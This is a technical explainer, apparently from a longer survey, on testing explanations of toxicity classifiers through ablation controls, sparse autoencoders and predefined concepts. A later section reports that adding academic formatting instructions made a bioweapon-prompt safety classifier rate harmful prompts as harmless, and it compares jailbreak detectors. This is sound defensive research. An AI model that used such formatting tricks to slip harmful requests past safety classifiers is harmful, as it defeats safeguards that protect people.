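The usual test is ablation. The analyst removes the part of a comment's vector that points in the direction of the cluster's centroid, then lets the classifier compute a new score:

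$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat c)\,\hat c$$

Here $h$ is the original vector and $\hat c$ is the centroid scaled to length one. The dot product $h \cdot \hat c$ measures how far $h$ extends in the centroid's direction. Subtracting that multiple of $\hat c$ from $h$ leaves a vector at right angles to the centroid. This step is called orthogonal projection.

Suppose a comment has the vector $h = (4, 1)$ and its cluster has the direction $\hat c = (0.8, 0.6)$. Then

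$$h \cdot \hat c = 4 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6 = 3.8$$

$$h' = (4, 1) - 3.8 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (0.96, -1.28)$$

The head is the part of the classifier that turns this vector into a score. If the head uses only the first coordinate, the logit (the number that $\sigma$ converts into a probability) falls from 4 to 0.96, and the probability that the comment is toxic falls from 0.98 to 0.72.

For any linear head with weights $w$, the fall in the logit is

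$$w \cdot h - w \cdot h' = (h \cdot \hat c)(w \cdot \hat c)$$

In the example, this is $3.8 \times 0.8 = 3.04$. The fall is large when both the comment and the classifier's weights point in roughly the same direction as the centroid. It does not depend on whether the members of the cluster have anything else in common.

In 2024, Yu and colleagues used a cruder version of the test. They subtracted the whole centroid from the classification token's vector without measuring how much of the centroid the comment contained. If the centroid in the example is $(4, 3)$, subtracting it gives $(0, -2)$ and a logit of 0.

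In RoBERTa's toxicity classifier, subtracting the centroid changed 46.4% of the verdicts and lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 51.8%, which is close to random guessing. Subtracting random vectors of the same length changed only 0.13% of the verdicts. Yu and colleagues concluded that the clusters play a crucial role in the decisions. But if a comment's vector is near its centroid, subtracting the centroid leaves almost no signal for the head to classify, so any accurate description of where the vector lies would produce a similar result.

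### Confidence changes on toxic comments

In 2026, Yu and colleagues used orthogonal projection to compare VQLC, their vector quantization method, with K-means and LACOAT. They removed the direction of the cluster assigned to each comment's decision representation and measured the average change in the model's confidence. These are the results on Jigsaw toxicity data:

| Method | RoBERTa | Llama 2 | Qwen |
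|---|---|---|---|
| VQLC | 0.466 | 0.123 | 0.168 |
| K-means | 0.483 | 0.050 | 0.157 |
| LACOAT | 0.481 | 0.080 | 0.167 |

They treat a larger change as better. On RoBERTa, K-means and LACOAT differ by only 0.002, and VQLC is about 0.02 lower. VQLC's result varied by about 0.001 between three runs with different starting points, so the starting point probably doesn't explain its lower figure. However, the runs used the same classifier and test data, so they can't show whether the order would hold for another toxicity classifier.

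The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. K-means comes first by confidence, but removing LACOAT's directions changed the most RoBERTa verdicts, at 47.7%, compared with 44.5% for K-means and 43.6% for VQLC.

All three methods may have reached the same limit. If a two-class model starts out almost certain and the ablation erases nearly everything it uses, its confidence falls from about 1 to 0.5, a change of 0.5. The changes on toxic comments and film reviews (0.484 to 0.499 for the reviews) are close to this. On news articles, which have four classes, the same loss would take the confidence from about 1 to 0.25, a change of 0.75, and RoBERTa's results were between 0.718 and 0.726. The similar figures show that all three methods find directions that matter a great deal to RoBERTa, but not that they find the same concepts or equally accurate ones.

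The differences are clearer on Llama 2, where VQLC had the largest effect on confidence and changed the most verdicts (13.6%, against 3.6% for K-means and 5.8% for LACOAT). On Qwen, VQLC's result varied by 0.016 between runs, which is more than its lead over either other method.

VQLC's larger change in confidence on Llama 2 could still mean either that it found a better concept or that the removal just did more damage. Its centroids are averages of its encoder's outputs, which can point in a different direction from the model's own vectors, so VQLC may be removing something other than the average of the cluster's members. The comparison doesn't include random or other unrelated directions, which could help distinguish the two explanations.

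### The class-direction objection

In the film-review classifiers that Yu and colleagues studied, 78% of last-layer clusters were class-based for BERT, 95% for RoBERTa and 94% for XLM-R. The centroid of such a cluster points largely in the direction that separates the classes, so removing it lowers the classifier's confidence regardless of what the cluster is named.

Training is likely to make the centroids of different toxic clusters similar. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) describes a pattern called neural collapse, in which the last-layer vectors of each class gather around the class average and the classifier's weights point towards the same averages. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documented it in networks trained for a long time. Toxicity classifiers may not reach this state, since fine-tuning is often short and toxic comments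 are usually a minority, but even a partial collapse would make the centroids similar.

The earlier example can show how the test goes wrong. Suppose the flagged comments form two equally large clusters, threats with the centroid $(4, 3)$ and slurs with the centroid $(4, -3)$. The average of all flagged comments is $(4, 0)$. The second coordinate separates threats from slurs, but the head reads only the first, so this difference has no effect on the verdict. Removing various directions from the threat at $(4, 1)$ gives:

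| Direction removed | New vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1) | 4 | 0.98 |
| Threat centroid | (0.96, −1.28) | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Slur centroid | (1.92, 2.56) | 1.92 | 0.87 |
| Average of all flagged comments | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Difference between threat centroid and that average | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.98 |

Removing what distinguishes threats from other flagged comments has no effect (last row), so the classifier does not rely on the concept of a threat. An analyst who tried only the threat centroid would conclude that it does. Comparing the threat centroid with the slur centroid would seem to confirm this, because removing the threat centroid has the larger effect. But the effect is larger only because the comment lies closer to the threat centroid, so the projection removes more of its vector.

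A test that rewards large falls in confidence will therefore favour clusters that represent the class as a whole. An analyst could get a very large fall by removing the classifier's weight vector, which takes the logit to zero in this example, but would learn only that the classifier flagged the comment as toxic because it seemed toxic.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) describes a closely related problem. To remove a concept such as gender from a model that predicts people's professions, researchers often train a probe to detect gender and remove the direction it uses. If gender and profession are correlated in the data, that direction can include information about profession. Removing that direction then makes the model worse at predicting professions, even if the model never used gender. The paper proves that this can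 happen even when the gender information alone is enough for the probe to predict gender perfectly.

Moderation data contains many such correlations. If comments about a religion are often toxic in the training data, a direction for that religion may partly be a direction for toxicity. If confidence falls when that direction is removed, this would not show that the classifier is biased against the religion.

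### Why random directions are a weak control

Researchers often compare the effect of removing a concept with that of removing a random direction. In a vector with hundreds of entries, a random direction is almost at right angles to everything the classifier uses. Averaged over all random directions $r$ of length one, the fall in the logit is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(h \cdot r)(w \cdot r)\bigr] = \frac{w \cdot h}{d}$$

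where $d$ is the number of entries. With 768 entries, the average random direction lowers a logit of 4 by about 0.005. Nearly any direction that has something to do with the classes will have a larger effect.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) shows how easy this control is to pass. Across 472 combinations of concept and model, removing the concept's direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by about $1/d$. Removing the concept's direction had a larger effect than removing any of the ten random directions in every case, including those for gemma-2-2b, whose results the paper calls uninformative.

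Another learned direction makes a harder control. Garg and colleagues compared the concept assigned to a comment's most important word with other concepts from their codebook. These are the accuracies on toxic comments after removing each kind of direction:

| Direction removed | RoBERTa | BERT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned concept | 61% | 74% | 58% |
| Other concepts | 89% | 86% | 65% |
| Random direction | 91% | 90% | 84% |

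For RoBERTa, removing other concepts did little more damage than removing random directions. For Qwen, removing other concepts accounted for most of the fall, so much of the effect was not specific to the assigned concept. On news articles, it did more damage to Qwen than removing the assigned concept did.

The RoBERTa result may be weaker evidence for the assigned concepts than it looks, because Garg and colleagues preferred comparison concepts that were far from the assigned one and did not require them to come from the same class. The assigned concept for a toxic comment may therefore have been mostly toxic and the comparison concepts mostly harmless. If so, the test would again have measured the class.

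*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses a stricter comparison for image classifiers. It looks for the concepts that lead a model to choose one class over a similar one, such as a beagle over an English foxhound, and compares the effect of removing them with the effect of removing concepts important to the class in general. A moderation team could similarly test whether removing a cluster affects decisions about threats more than removing the concepts that matter for all flagged comments does.

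### Controls within the flagged class

To test a cluster of 80 flagged threats, an analyst can draw 80 flagged comments at random, average their vectors, and remove the direction of that average from the threats' vectors. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how far the classifier's confidence falls when the comments in a set have nothing in common beyond being flagged. If removing the threats' own average lowers confidence by an amount within the range of the random sets, the result provides no evidence for the name "threats". Each random set should be as large as the cluster, because averages of fewer vectors vary more.

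Although this control exposes false results, it can also hide a real effect. The average of a random set is close to the class average, and removing it may already reduce the classifier to chance, in which case no cluster could have a noticeably larger effect. Comparing logits instead of probabilities helps a little, because probabilities near 0 and 1 barely change even when the logit changes considerably.

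A more direct control removes only the part of the centroid that differs from the class average. Let $\mu$ be the average of all flagged comments and let $\hat\delta$ be $c - \mu$ scaled to length one. The analyst then computes

$$h' = h - \bigl((h - \mu) \cdot \hat\delta\bigr)\,\hat\delta$$

The comment now has the value of an average flagged comment along $\hat\delta$ and is unchanged in every other direction. In the example, $\hat\delta$ is $(0, 1)$ and the threat moves from $(4, 1)$ to $(4, 0)$, but its score does not change. The analyst should do the same to flagged comments outside the cluster. If the direction concerns threats, threats should lose more of their score than slurs do.

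At the last layer of a classifier with a linear head, $w \cdot (c - \mu)$ is exactly the difference between the cluster's average logit and the average logit of all flagged comments. The ablation can therefore have an effect only if the classifier gives the cluster unusually high or low scores, which an analyst could see by averaging the scores. If the classifier outputs a single toxicity score, its last layer can't reveal a separate role for threats, because only the comment's apparent toxicity still affects the output at that point.

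A classifier with several scores, such as OpenAI's 2022 moderation model, allows more tests because each category can have its own weights. Removing $\hat\delta$ might lower the violence score without affecting the hate score.

### Testing an earlier layer

In an earlier layer, the rest of the network can still treat threats and slurs differently. Suppose the example's vectors come from such a layer, and the remaining layers compute the logit as

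$$x + 0.5\max(0, y)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two coordinates. Take a polite threat at $(-1, 3)$. Its logit is 0.5 and its probability 0.62, so the classifier flags it. Setting $y$ to the flagged average of 0 lowers the logit to −1 and the probability to 0.27, so the comment passes. A slur at $(4, -3)$ has a logit of 4 before and after the same change. This would be good evidence that the information separating threats from slurs contributes to verdicts on threats.

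The analyst has to put the altered vector back into the classifier and run the remaining layers. Garg and colleagues instead trained a new two-layer probe on the original sentence vectors and measured how well it classified the altered ones. The probe's accuracy shows whether the removed direction was useful to the probe, which could have learned to use anything in the vectors, but the original classifier's later layers may use something different.

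At an earlier layer, the analyst also has more than one vector to alter. If the analyst removes a direction only from the classification token at layer 8, later layers can recover the same information from the word vectors. Removing it from every token prevents this but does more damage. Later layers may also compensate for the loss in other ways, so an unchanged verdict does not prove that the classifier did not use the direction.

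Earlier layers have fewer class-based clusters, so the class direction is less of a problem. The centroids may still share a large component that reflects what all comments have in common, such as being in English. Subtracting an average therefore helps there too, but when a cluster contains both flagged and harmless comments, the analyst may need to subtract the average of all comments.

### Removing too much or too little

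Even a well-chosen direction may carry several kinds of information. In an example from *PaCE* (2024), the directions for "red" and "apple" overlap, so removing "red" by orthogonal projection also removes part of "apple". *PaCE* instead describes the vector as a combination of many known concept directions and subtracts only the contribution of "red". For a moderation classifier, this would require directions for everything that tends to accompany threats, including insults and swearing. If the directions are linearly dependent, there may also be several ways to divide the same vector among them.

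Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, showed how much the removal method matters. They tested whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. One popular method, INLP, repeatedly trains a probe and removes the direction it finds. INLP used 779 projections to remove information about grammatical relations between words, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 9%. But the same number of random projections lowered it to 5%, so the fall was not evidence that BERT uses grammatical information.

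Another method, mean projection, removes the direction given by the difference between each category's average vector and the average of all the others. Accuracy fell to 79% after only 41 of these projections, compared with 94% after 41 random ones. For a cluster, the corresponding direction is the difference between its centroid and the average of the flagged class.

As a final check, they added the correct grammatical labels back to the altered vectors. Accuracy rose to about 97%, which suggests that the ablation had removed little else. This check would be less informative for a cluster of threats. Since threats are nearly always toxic, the label "threat" would be enough for the classifier to reach the correct verdict, whatever else the ablation had removed.

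Separate probes can measure the quality of a removal more directly. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, define completeness as how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property and selectivity as how little it changes other properties. They combine the two scores, $C$ and $S$, as

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has an overall score of only 0.45. For a cluster of threats, one probe could test whether threats are still recognisable after the removal, and others could test whether information about swearing, topic and length remains.

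Canby and colleagues tested several methods of removing or changing the information about grammatical number in BERT, using sentences in which the verb had to agree with a singular or plural subject. No method was reliable at every layer. Methods that removed the information were far less reliable than those that changed it from singular to plural. In content moderation, it may also be better to make a threat's vector resemble that of a harmless comment than to erase the direction.

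### Vectors outside the normal range

Ablation can create vectors that no real comment would produce. In the example, projection moved the threat to $(0.96, -1.28)$, which is far from both clusters of flagged comments. Training did not include such vectors, so the classifier's response to them may reveal little about how it handles ordinary comments.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions move vectors outside their normal distribution. Even combining parts of two real vectors can do this. If the vectors of a class fill a circle, taking the first coordinate from a point on its right edge and the second from a point on its top edge gives a point outside the circle. The change is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a part of the network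 that ordinary inputs never use, because the output may then change as expected for the wrong reason.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether researchers could detect when an intervention produces the expected answer only by activating a pathway that is normally inactive. Liu and Chen added hidden pathways, designed so that no test prompt would activate them, to four language models and ran 1.4 million interventions. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which interventions had needed them to produce the expected answer.

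Measuring how far an altered vector was from normal ones did not work. On a task where the model had to choose between "he" and "she", two common distance measures had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing. Liu and Chen got better results by forcing neurons in later layers to stay within their ranges on ordinary prompts and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This check had AUCs of 0.82 or more when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but it was often little better than chance when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

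The hidden pathways were artificial, and the problem may be rare in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in individual neurons. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% in one experiment that excluded the most obvious directions. An analyst who removes a direction at layer 8 should therefore run the same check on layers 9 to 12. Hidden pathways are not a concern for a linear head at the last layer, because there are no later neurons to activate.

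The result of the test also depends on the replacement value. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting parts of an image classifier to zero did much less damage than setting them to their average. If a cluster seems important with one replacement value and irrelevant with another, the analyst should report both results.

### Editing the comment

Changing the comment itself avoids artificial vectors. Yu and colleagues replaced "laughing" with "kidding" in a film review that their classifier had got wrong. This corrected the verdict, and LACOAT then assigned the review to a different cluster. But they had used software that searches for edits that change the verdict. In a layer where nearly every cluster belongs to a single class, a change of verdict will usually mean a change of cluster too, so the example is weak evidence that the first cluster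 caused the error.

A better test is to choose the edits in advance. In "Watch your back on the way home tonight", replacing "back" with "step" removes the threat. Replacing "home tonight" with "to work tomorrow" changes more words but keeps the threat. If the score falls after the first edit but not after the second, the classifier responds to either the threat or the phrase "watch your back". Pairs with many different wordings would help separate these two possibilities.

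Kumar and colleagues point out that for most concepts nobody knows the correct edit. For example, removing sarcasm from a comment usually also changes its meaning and tone. Edits also test how the classifier responds to threats without showing whether the cluster plays a part in that response.

To measure how much of an edit's effect passes through the cluster's direction $\hat\delta$, an analyst can run the original and edited comments through the classifier and copy only the edited comment's value along $\hat\delta$ into the original's vector at an earlier layer. Suppose the edit lowers the logit from 2 to −1, and copying this one value lowers it from 2 to 1.4. The cluster's direction accounts for 0.6 of the 3 points, or 20% of the effect. If copying the value changes nothing, the classifier responds to the edit through some other part of the vector, and the cluster does not explain why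 the classifier flagged the comment.

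## Sparse features and predefined concepts as alternatives

Someone posts "My brother just texted me 'I will end you' because I ate his fries". The comment contains a threat, a quotation and a joke, but K-means, Ward's method and vector quantization each put its representation in only one cluster. If an analyst has named that cluster "threats", the explanation leaves out the quotation and the joke, which make the comment harmless. Giving each combination of properties its own cluster soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations, most of which would contain very few comments.

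Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit by describing a representation as several features at once. Another option is to choose concepts in advance, such as "threat" and "insult", and measure each one separately.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites a representation as a few active features out of thousands. Its encoder computes a list of feature activations $z$ from the vector $h$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

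$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of the active features' directions, plus a constant. For the comment about the fries, an SAE might activate "threat" at 3.1, "joke" at 2.0 and "quotation" at 1.4 (invented numbers). K-means corresponds to the special case where exactly one feature is active, always at strength 1, with the centroid as its direction.

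Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, give the usual loss for this type of SAE as

$$\frac{\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average vector in the training batch. The fraction is the share of the variation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, helps to prevent "dead" features that never activate. Nothing in this loss refers to the classifier's verdict, or to whether a person could understand the features.

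The analyst has to choose $k$, just as they have to choose $K$ in K-means. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 20,480 features on one layer of a small Qwen model and searched them for features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror. They found 366 such features with $k=20$, 1,160 with $k=200$, 264 with $k=1{,}000$ and none with $k=2{,}000$. The number of safety concepts that an SAE finds therefore depends partly on its settings.

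### Features that respond to unrelated things

An SAE feature can appear to represent a single concept in its strongest examples and still respond to something else. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on a BERT model that sorts news articles by topic. One feature's strongest activations were all on mentions of the Space Shuttle, but it also responded weakly to the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. Another feature responded most strongly to nuclear weapons and more weakly to international conflict in general.

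A feature an analyst has named "death threats" could also activate weakly on "she killed it on stage". If the analyst reads only the 20 strongest examples, the name will seem accurate, but it may be wrong for most of the comments that activate the feature. Cluster names have a similar problem when they fit only the members near the centroid.

Weng and colleagues tested feature names more strictly. They had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then had a model use the explanation to predict where the feature would be active in new text. With the best of three explainers, DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.33, which means an explanation accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activity. Some of the shortfall may be due to the model making the predictions rather than the explanations.

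Even so, SAEs can reveal much finer distinctions than policy categories do. Weng and colleagues collected 1,758 safety-related features, 309 of them about pornography. Their SAEs had separate features for sex tapes, the addresses of adult websites, and slang for sex workers. A moderation team could use such a list to find harms that its policy treats as one category but the model represents separately.

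### Relating features to errors

With thousands of features, a developer needs to know which ones to look at first. Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer, a tool that ranks features by the errors associated with them. For each feature, it counts how many of the texts that activate it fall into each combination of predicted and true label. A developer investigating false alarms could select "predicted toxic, actually harmless" and see the features for which this error is most common.

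Suppose that 30% of the 200 comments that activate a "quotation" feature are false alarms, compared with 3% of all comments. This would be a good reason to examine how the classifier treats quotations. But a feature active on only three comments, two of them false alarms, would rank higher at 67%, so the developer also has to check how often each feature is active, which SAEfarer shows next to the error rate.

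The ranking counts weak activations as much as strong ones, which makes it vulnerable to cases like "shuttled". It also shows only that a feature and an error occur together. For example, quotations might coincide with errors only because they are common in long comments, which the classifier might handle poorly.

Five PhD students who work on interpretability tried SAEfarer on the news classifier for 30 minutes each. They generally found the rankings helpful, but some features had no clear meaning. The short excerpts also made it hard to tell whether the classifier was wrong or the article was mislabeled. Most wanted to see all the features active on a given text, which SAEfarer did not offer.

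In an example from Le Bail and colleagues, a model classified a report on Lithuania's Olympic basketball win over the United States as world news instead of sport. Three extracted concepts were active, two associated with sport and one with world news. The world-news concept responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the tag of a news agency. They conclude that the tag led to the error. Deleting it and running the classifier again would be a simple test. A single cluster could have shown that the article resembled world news, but not that the sport concepts were also active.

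### ClassifSAE on offensive tweets

Researchers usually train SAEs on large amounts of general text, so most features have little to do with a given classification task. Le Bail and colleagues developed ClassifSAE to concentrate the features relevant to the task in a small group. It uses one vector per text, from the same token as the decision representation. While the SAE learns to reconstruct these vectors, a small classifier learns to reproduce the original model's decisions from that group of features. A penalty also discourages any feature from being active on more than 10% of texts. In the experiments, each method had to find 20 concepts.

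They evaluated the concepts in three ways:

- Completeness is the share of texts for which the verdict stays the same when the vector rebuilt from the concepts replaces the original.
- Causality is the share of verdicts that change when one concept is set to zero, counting only texts in which it was active.
- Interpretability is the average similarity between texts that activate the same concept, according to a Sentence-BERT model.

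Scoring a concept only on the texts in which it is active matters for rare harms. If a concept is active in 1% of comments and determines the classifier's decision on half of those, its score is 50%, but it would be 0.5% if averaged over all comments.

One of the four datasets, TweetEval Offensive, contains tweets labelled as offensive or not. Completeness for ClassifSAE was between 93% and 99% across seven models. The other results were less consistent:

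| Model | Verdicts changed, plain SAE | Verdicts changed, ClassifSAE | Similarity, plain SAE | Similarity, ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.7% | 10.3% | 0.220 | 0.249 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.5% | 12.4% | 0.208 | 0.234 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.0% | 9.7% | 0.207 | 0.226 |
| Pythia-1B | 8.4% | 4.7% | 0.202 | 0.233 |
| GPT-J | 17.5% | 9.6% | 0.203 | 0.238 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.7% | 7.3% | 0.210 | 0.249 |
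| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.207 | 0.222 |

ClassifSAE's concepts had a much larger effect than the plain SAE's on the two encoders, but a smaller effect on three of the five language models. The smaller effect isn't necessarily a failure, because the plain SAE's features were very broad in at least two of the language models. They were active on average on 43% of tweets in GPT-J and 36% in Llama, compared with about 10% and 9% for ClassifSAE's. Features that broad may represent little more than the class, as class-based clusters do.

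The gain in similarity is consistent but small, from an average of 0.21 to 0.24 on a scale where identical texts score 1. The measure uses Sentence-BERT, which mainly compares what texts are about, so a feature that responds to sarcasm or quotation on many subjects would score badly even if it were perfectly consistent.

### Sparse features against clusters

Yu and colleagues compared an SAE directly with VQLC, their vector quantization method. On Jigsaw toxicity data, removing the direction of the VQLC concept assigned to a comment changed the confidence of a Qwen model by 0.304 on average. For the comment's top SAE feature, the change was only 0.093. (The model was newer than the Qwen model in their comparison with K-means, so the figures from the two experiments are not comparable.)

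The top feature is a weak baseline for two reasons. First, an SAE divides a representation among several features, so removing one should remove only part of the information, whereas a VQLC centroid combines everything its members have in common, including their class. Second, Yu and colleagues did not remove the feature's own direction. They removed the average of all the token vectors with the same top feature, which effectively turned the SAE into another clustering method.

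They also tested other versions:

| Part removed | Change in confidence | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| VQLC concept | 0.304 | 56.8% |
| Average vector for the top SAE feature | 0.093 | 10.7% |
| Average vector for the top five as a set | 0.183 | 11.5% |
| The top SAE feature itself | 0.103 | 1.5% |
| The top five SAE features themselves | 0.327 | 28.4% |

Setting the top five SAE features to zero changed confidence slightly more than removing the VQLC concept did, but changed half as many verdicts. Part of the SAE's effect may come from errors in rebuilding the vector, unless the comparison starts from the rebuilt vector with all its features intact.

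The SAE did worse than VQLC on toxic comments with a Gemma model. Removing a VQLC concept changed the model's confidence by 0.130, compared with 0.039 for removing the top SAE feature and 0.024 for removing the top five. The effect may have been smaller with five because some of the features pushed the score in opposite directions. On news articles, however, removing even one SAE feature from Gemma had a larger effect than removing a VQLC concept.

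These figures don't show which method explains the verdicts better. Yu and colleagues call the SAE a complementary comparison because it represents information differently. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier distinguishes a quoted threat from a real one would learn more from a small effect traced to a "quotation" feature than from a large effect produced by a cluster of generally toxic comments.

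### The academic style feature

In an early experiment at Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise prompts seeking help with biological weapons, some using a language model's raw activations and others using SAE features. They found a feature that affected a classifier's verdicts for a bad reason, but described their results, reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), as preliminary.

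One feature in the feature-based classifier had a large negative weight, so it counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless. It responded to instructions about the format of academic publications, such as the number of words or the use of italics. In three of the synthetic datasets, it was active on 10 to 15% of prompts, most of them harmless. The classifier had learned a real correlation in its training data, although such formatting instructions do not make a prompt harmless.

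When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic test sets and stayed about the same on prompts written by people. Someone looking only at these results would have concluded that the feature was useful and missed the problem.

They then made three versions of each of 300 harmful training prompts by adding academic formatting instructions. The classifier rated almost all 900 new prompts as harmless. This is strong evidence that the explanation was faithful, since they had used the feature to predict how an edit would change the verdict. The classifier that used raw activations failed in the same way, so the SAE had exposed a flaw in the training data that affected both classifiers. When they looked for a similar weakness using only the raw activations, they found polite phrases of thanks, which had far less effect.

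### Detecting harm with sparse features

A platform might want to base its classifier on SAE features if they are easier to understand than raw activations. Bricken and colleagues found that classifiers built on either performed about equally well. Features did better on prompts translated into other languages or written in unusual encodings, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90. With a larger model, raw activations were slightly better on prompts written by people. The comparison favored the SAEs because their training data included extra biology text.

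A newer comparison is much less favourable to SAEs. In 2026, Rahman, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, tested how well both kinds of input identify jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Raw activations did better on all four models:

| Model | AUC, raw activations | AUC, SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
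| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE features did no better than chance. Rahman attributes the gap to the SAE's training, which rewards it for rebuilding the directions in which vectors vary most. The SAE may discard a direction in which they vary little, even if that direction separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. Consistent with this explanation, Bricken and colleagues found that a classifier trained on only the part of the activations that their SAE had failed to rebuild performed about as well as one trained on the features.

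Rahman suggests using raw activations to detect harmful prompts and SAE features to explain the results. At least one of the ten most active features had a safety-related name in 98% of harmful prompts, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same is true of harmless prompts. More fundamentally, if raw activations work better for detection because they contain information that the SAE discards, SAE features can't explain the verdicts that depend on that information. Their names would still seem plausible to a moderator, even where they don't reflect why the detector flagged the prompt.

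### Concepts chosen in advance

A developer who already knows which concepts matter can test for them directly. *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used five of the labels in Civil Comments: obscenity, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit content. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect toxicity, copied it, and retrained the last layer of the copy to recognise the five concepts. This left the original classifier unchanged, so a platform can apply the method to a model it already uses.

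The method, called Concept Gradients, asks how the toxicity score $f$ would change if the vector moved in the direction that raises the concept score $g$ fastest:

$$\text{CG} = \frac{\nabla g \cdot \nabla f}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}$$

The gradients $\nabla f$ and $\nabla g$ list how strongly each score responds to each entry of the vector. A CG of 0.2 for "threat" means that a small movement in this direction raises the toxicity score by 0.2 for each unit it raises the threat score.

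Garg, Singh and colleagues describe this explanation as more causal than those from earlier gradient methods, but the class can still distort the result. Suppose the toxicity score is $f = x$ and the threat score is $g = x + 2y$, where $x$ separates toxic comments from harmless ones and $y$ separates threats from slurs. The gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$, so CG is $1/5 = 0.2$. This result suggests that threats matter to the classifier, although the toxicity score does not depend on $y$, the only number that separates threats from slurs.

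Predefined concepts have the advantage that the concept model can be tested against human labels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.93 for sexually explicit content, 0.84 for obscenity and 0.76 for insults, but only 0.61 for both threats and identity attacks. Explanations that mention threats are therefore less reliable than those that mention obscenity. The labels were also very broad. A comment counted as a threat if its threat score was above zero, even if most raters saw no threat in it.

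The labels overlap too, since many insults are obscene. Garg, Singh and colleagues got better results when they analysed each concept separately than when they analysed all five together. But the separate scores can count the same information twice, so adding them up doesn't fully explain the classifier's decision.

### Building concepts into the classifier

With all the methods above, the classifier may not use the concept to compute its verdict. A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem in the same way as ECO-Concept, by computing the verdict from concept scores alone. The original design requires a predefined list of concepts and training labels for each one.

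*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) keeps the concept bottleneck but does not use a predefined list of concepts. At several layers, a small module converts each token's vector into concept activations, and a learned gate controls how much of each passes through. The model summarises these activations for the whole comment and predicts the labels from the summaries alone. The developer chooses the number of concepts, but training determines what they represent. Language models name the concepts only after training, so they can be as hard to name as clusters or SAE features. Ranjbar and colleagues report that some names were too broad or misleading.

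F1 scores on Civil Comments fell slightly, from 0.716 to 0.708 for toxicity and from 0.594 to 0.579 on average across six labels, including threat and insult. On a dataset with 28 emotion labels, the average fell further, from 0.523 to 0.459, mostly because of rare emotions. That average was 0.509 when only the concept modules and the final classifier were trained, using a frozen encoder that had already learned the task.

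To test whether the toxicity model relied on its concepts, they removed those that contributed most to each correct toxic verdict. The predicted probability fell by 0.347 on average, compared with 0.003 when they removed the same number at random. A large gap is expected, since only about 22 concepts were noticeably active and a random choice would mostly hit inactive ones. On the emotion data, a version trained without any pressure towards clear concepts had a larger gap than the main model (0.368 against 0.282). The test shows that the verdict depends on the concepts' values, but it doesn't show that the concepts are named correctly.

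Developers can also adjust a model through its built-in concepts. To make the toxicity model less sensitive to the names of groups, Ranjbar and colleagues froze it and trained only a small set of weights on its concepts, plus a correction to each label's score. Swapping one group's name for another then changed the toxicity score about half as much as before. The model also became better at ranking harmless comments that mention a group below toxic comments that do not (AUC rose from 0.904 to 0.934), but worse at ranking toxic comments that mention a group above harmless comments that do not (AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.951). A platform would have to decide whether fewer false alarms about a group are worth missing more attacks on it.

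### Which approach suits which question

| | Clusters | Sparse features | Predefined concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Can reveal groups that nobody expected | Can reveal unexpected properties, often very specific ones | Limited to the list |
| Overlap | One cluster per representation | Several features per representation | Several concepts per comment |
| Coverage | Usually includes every comment, even if it fits badly | Omits what the SAE cannot rebuild | Omits everything that is not on the list |
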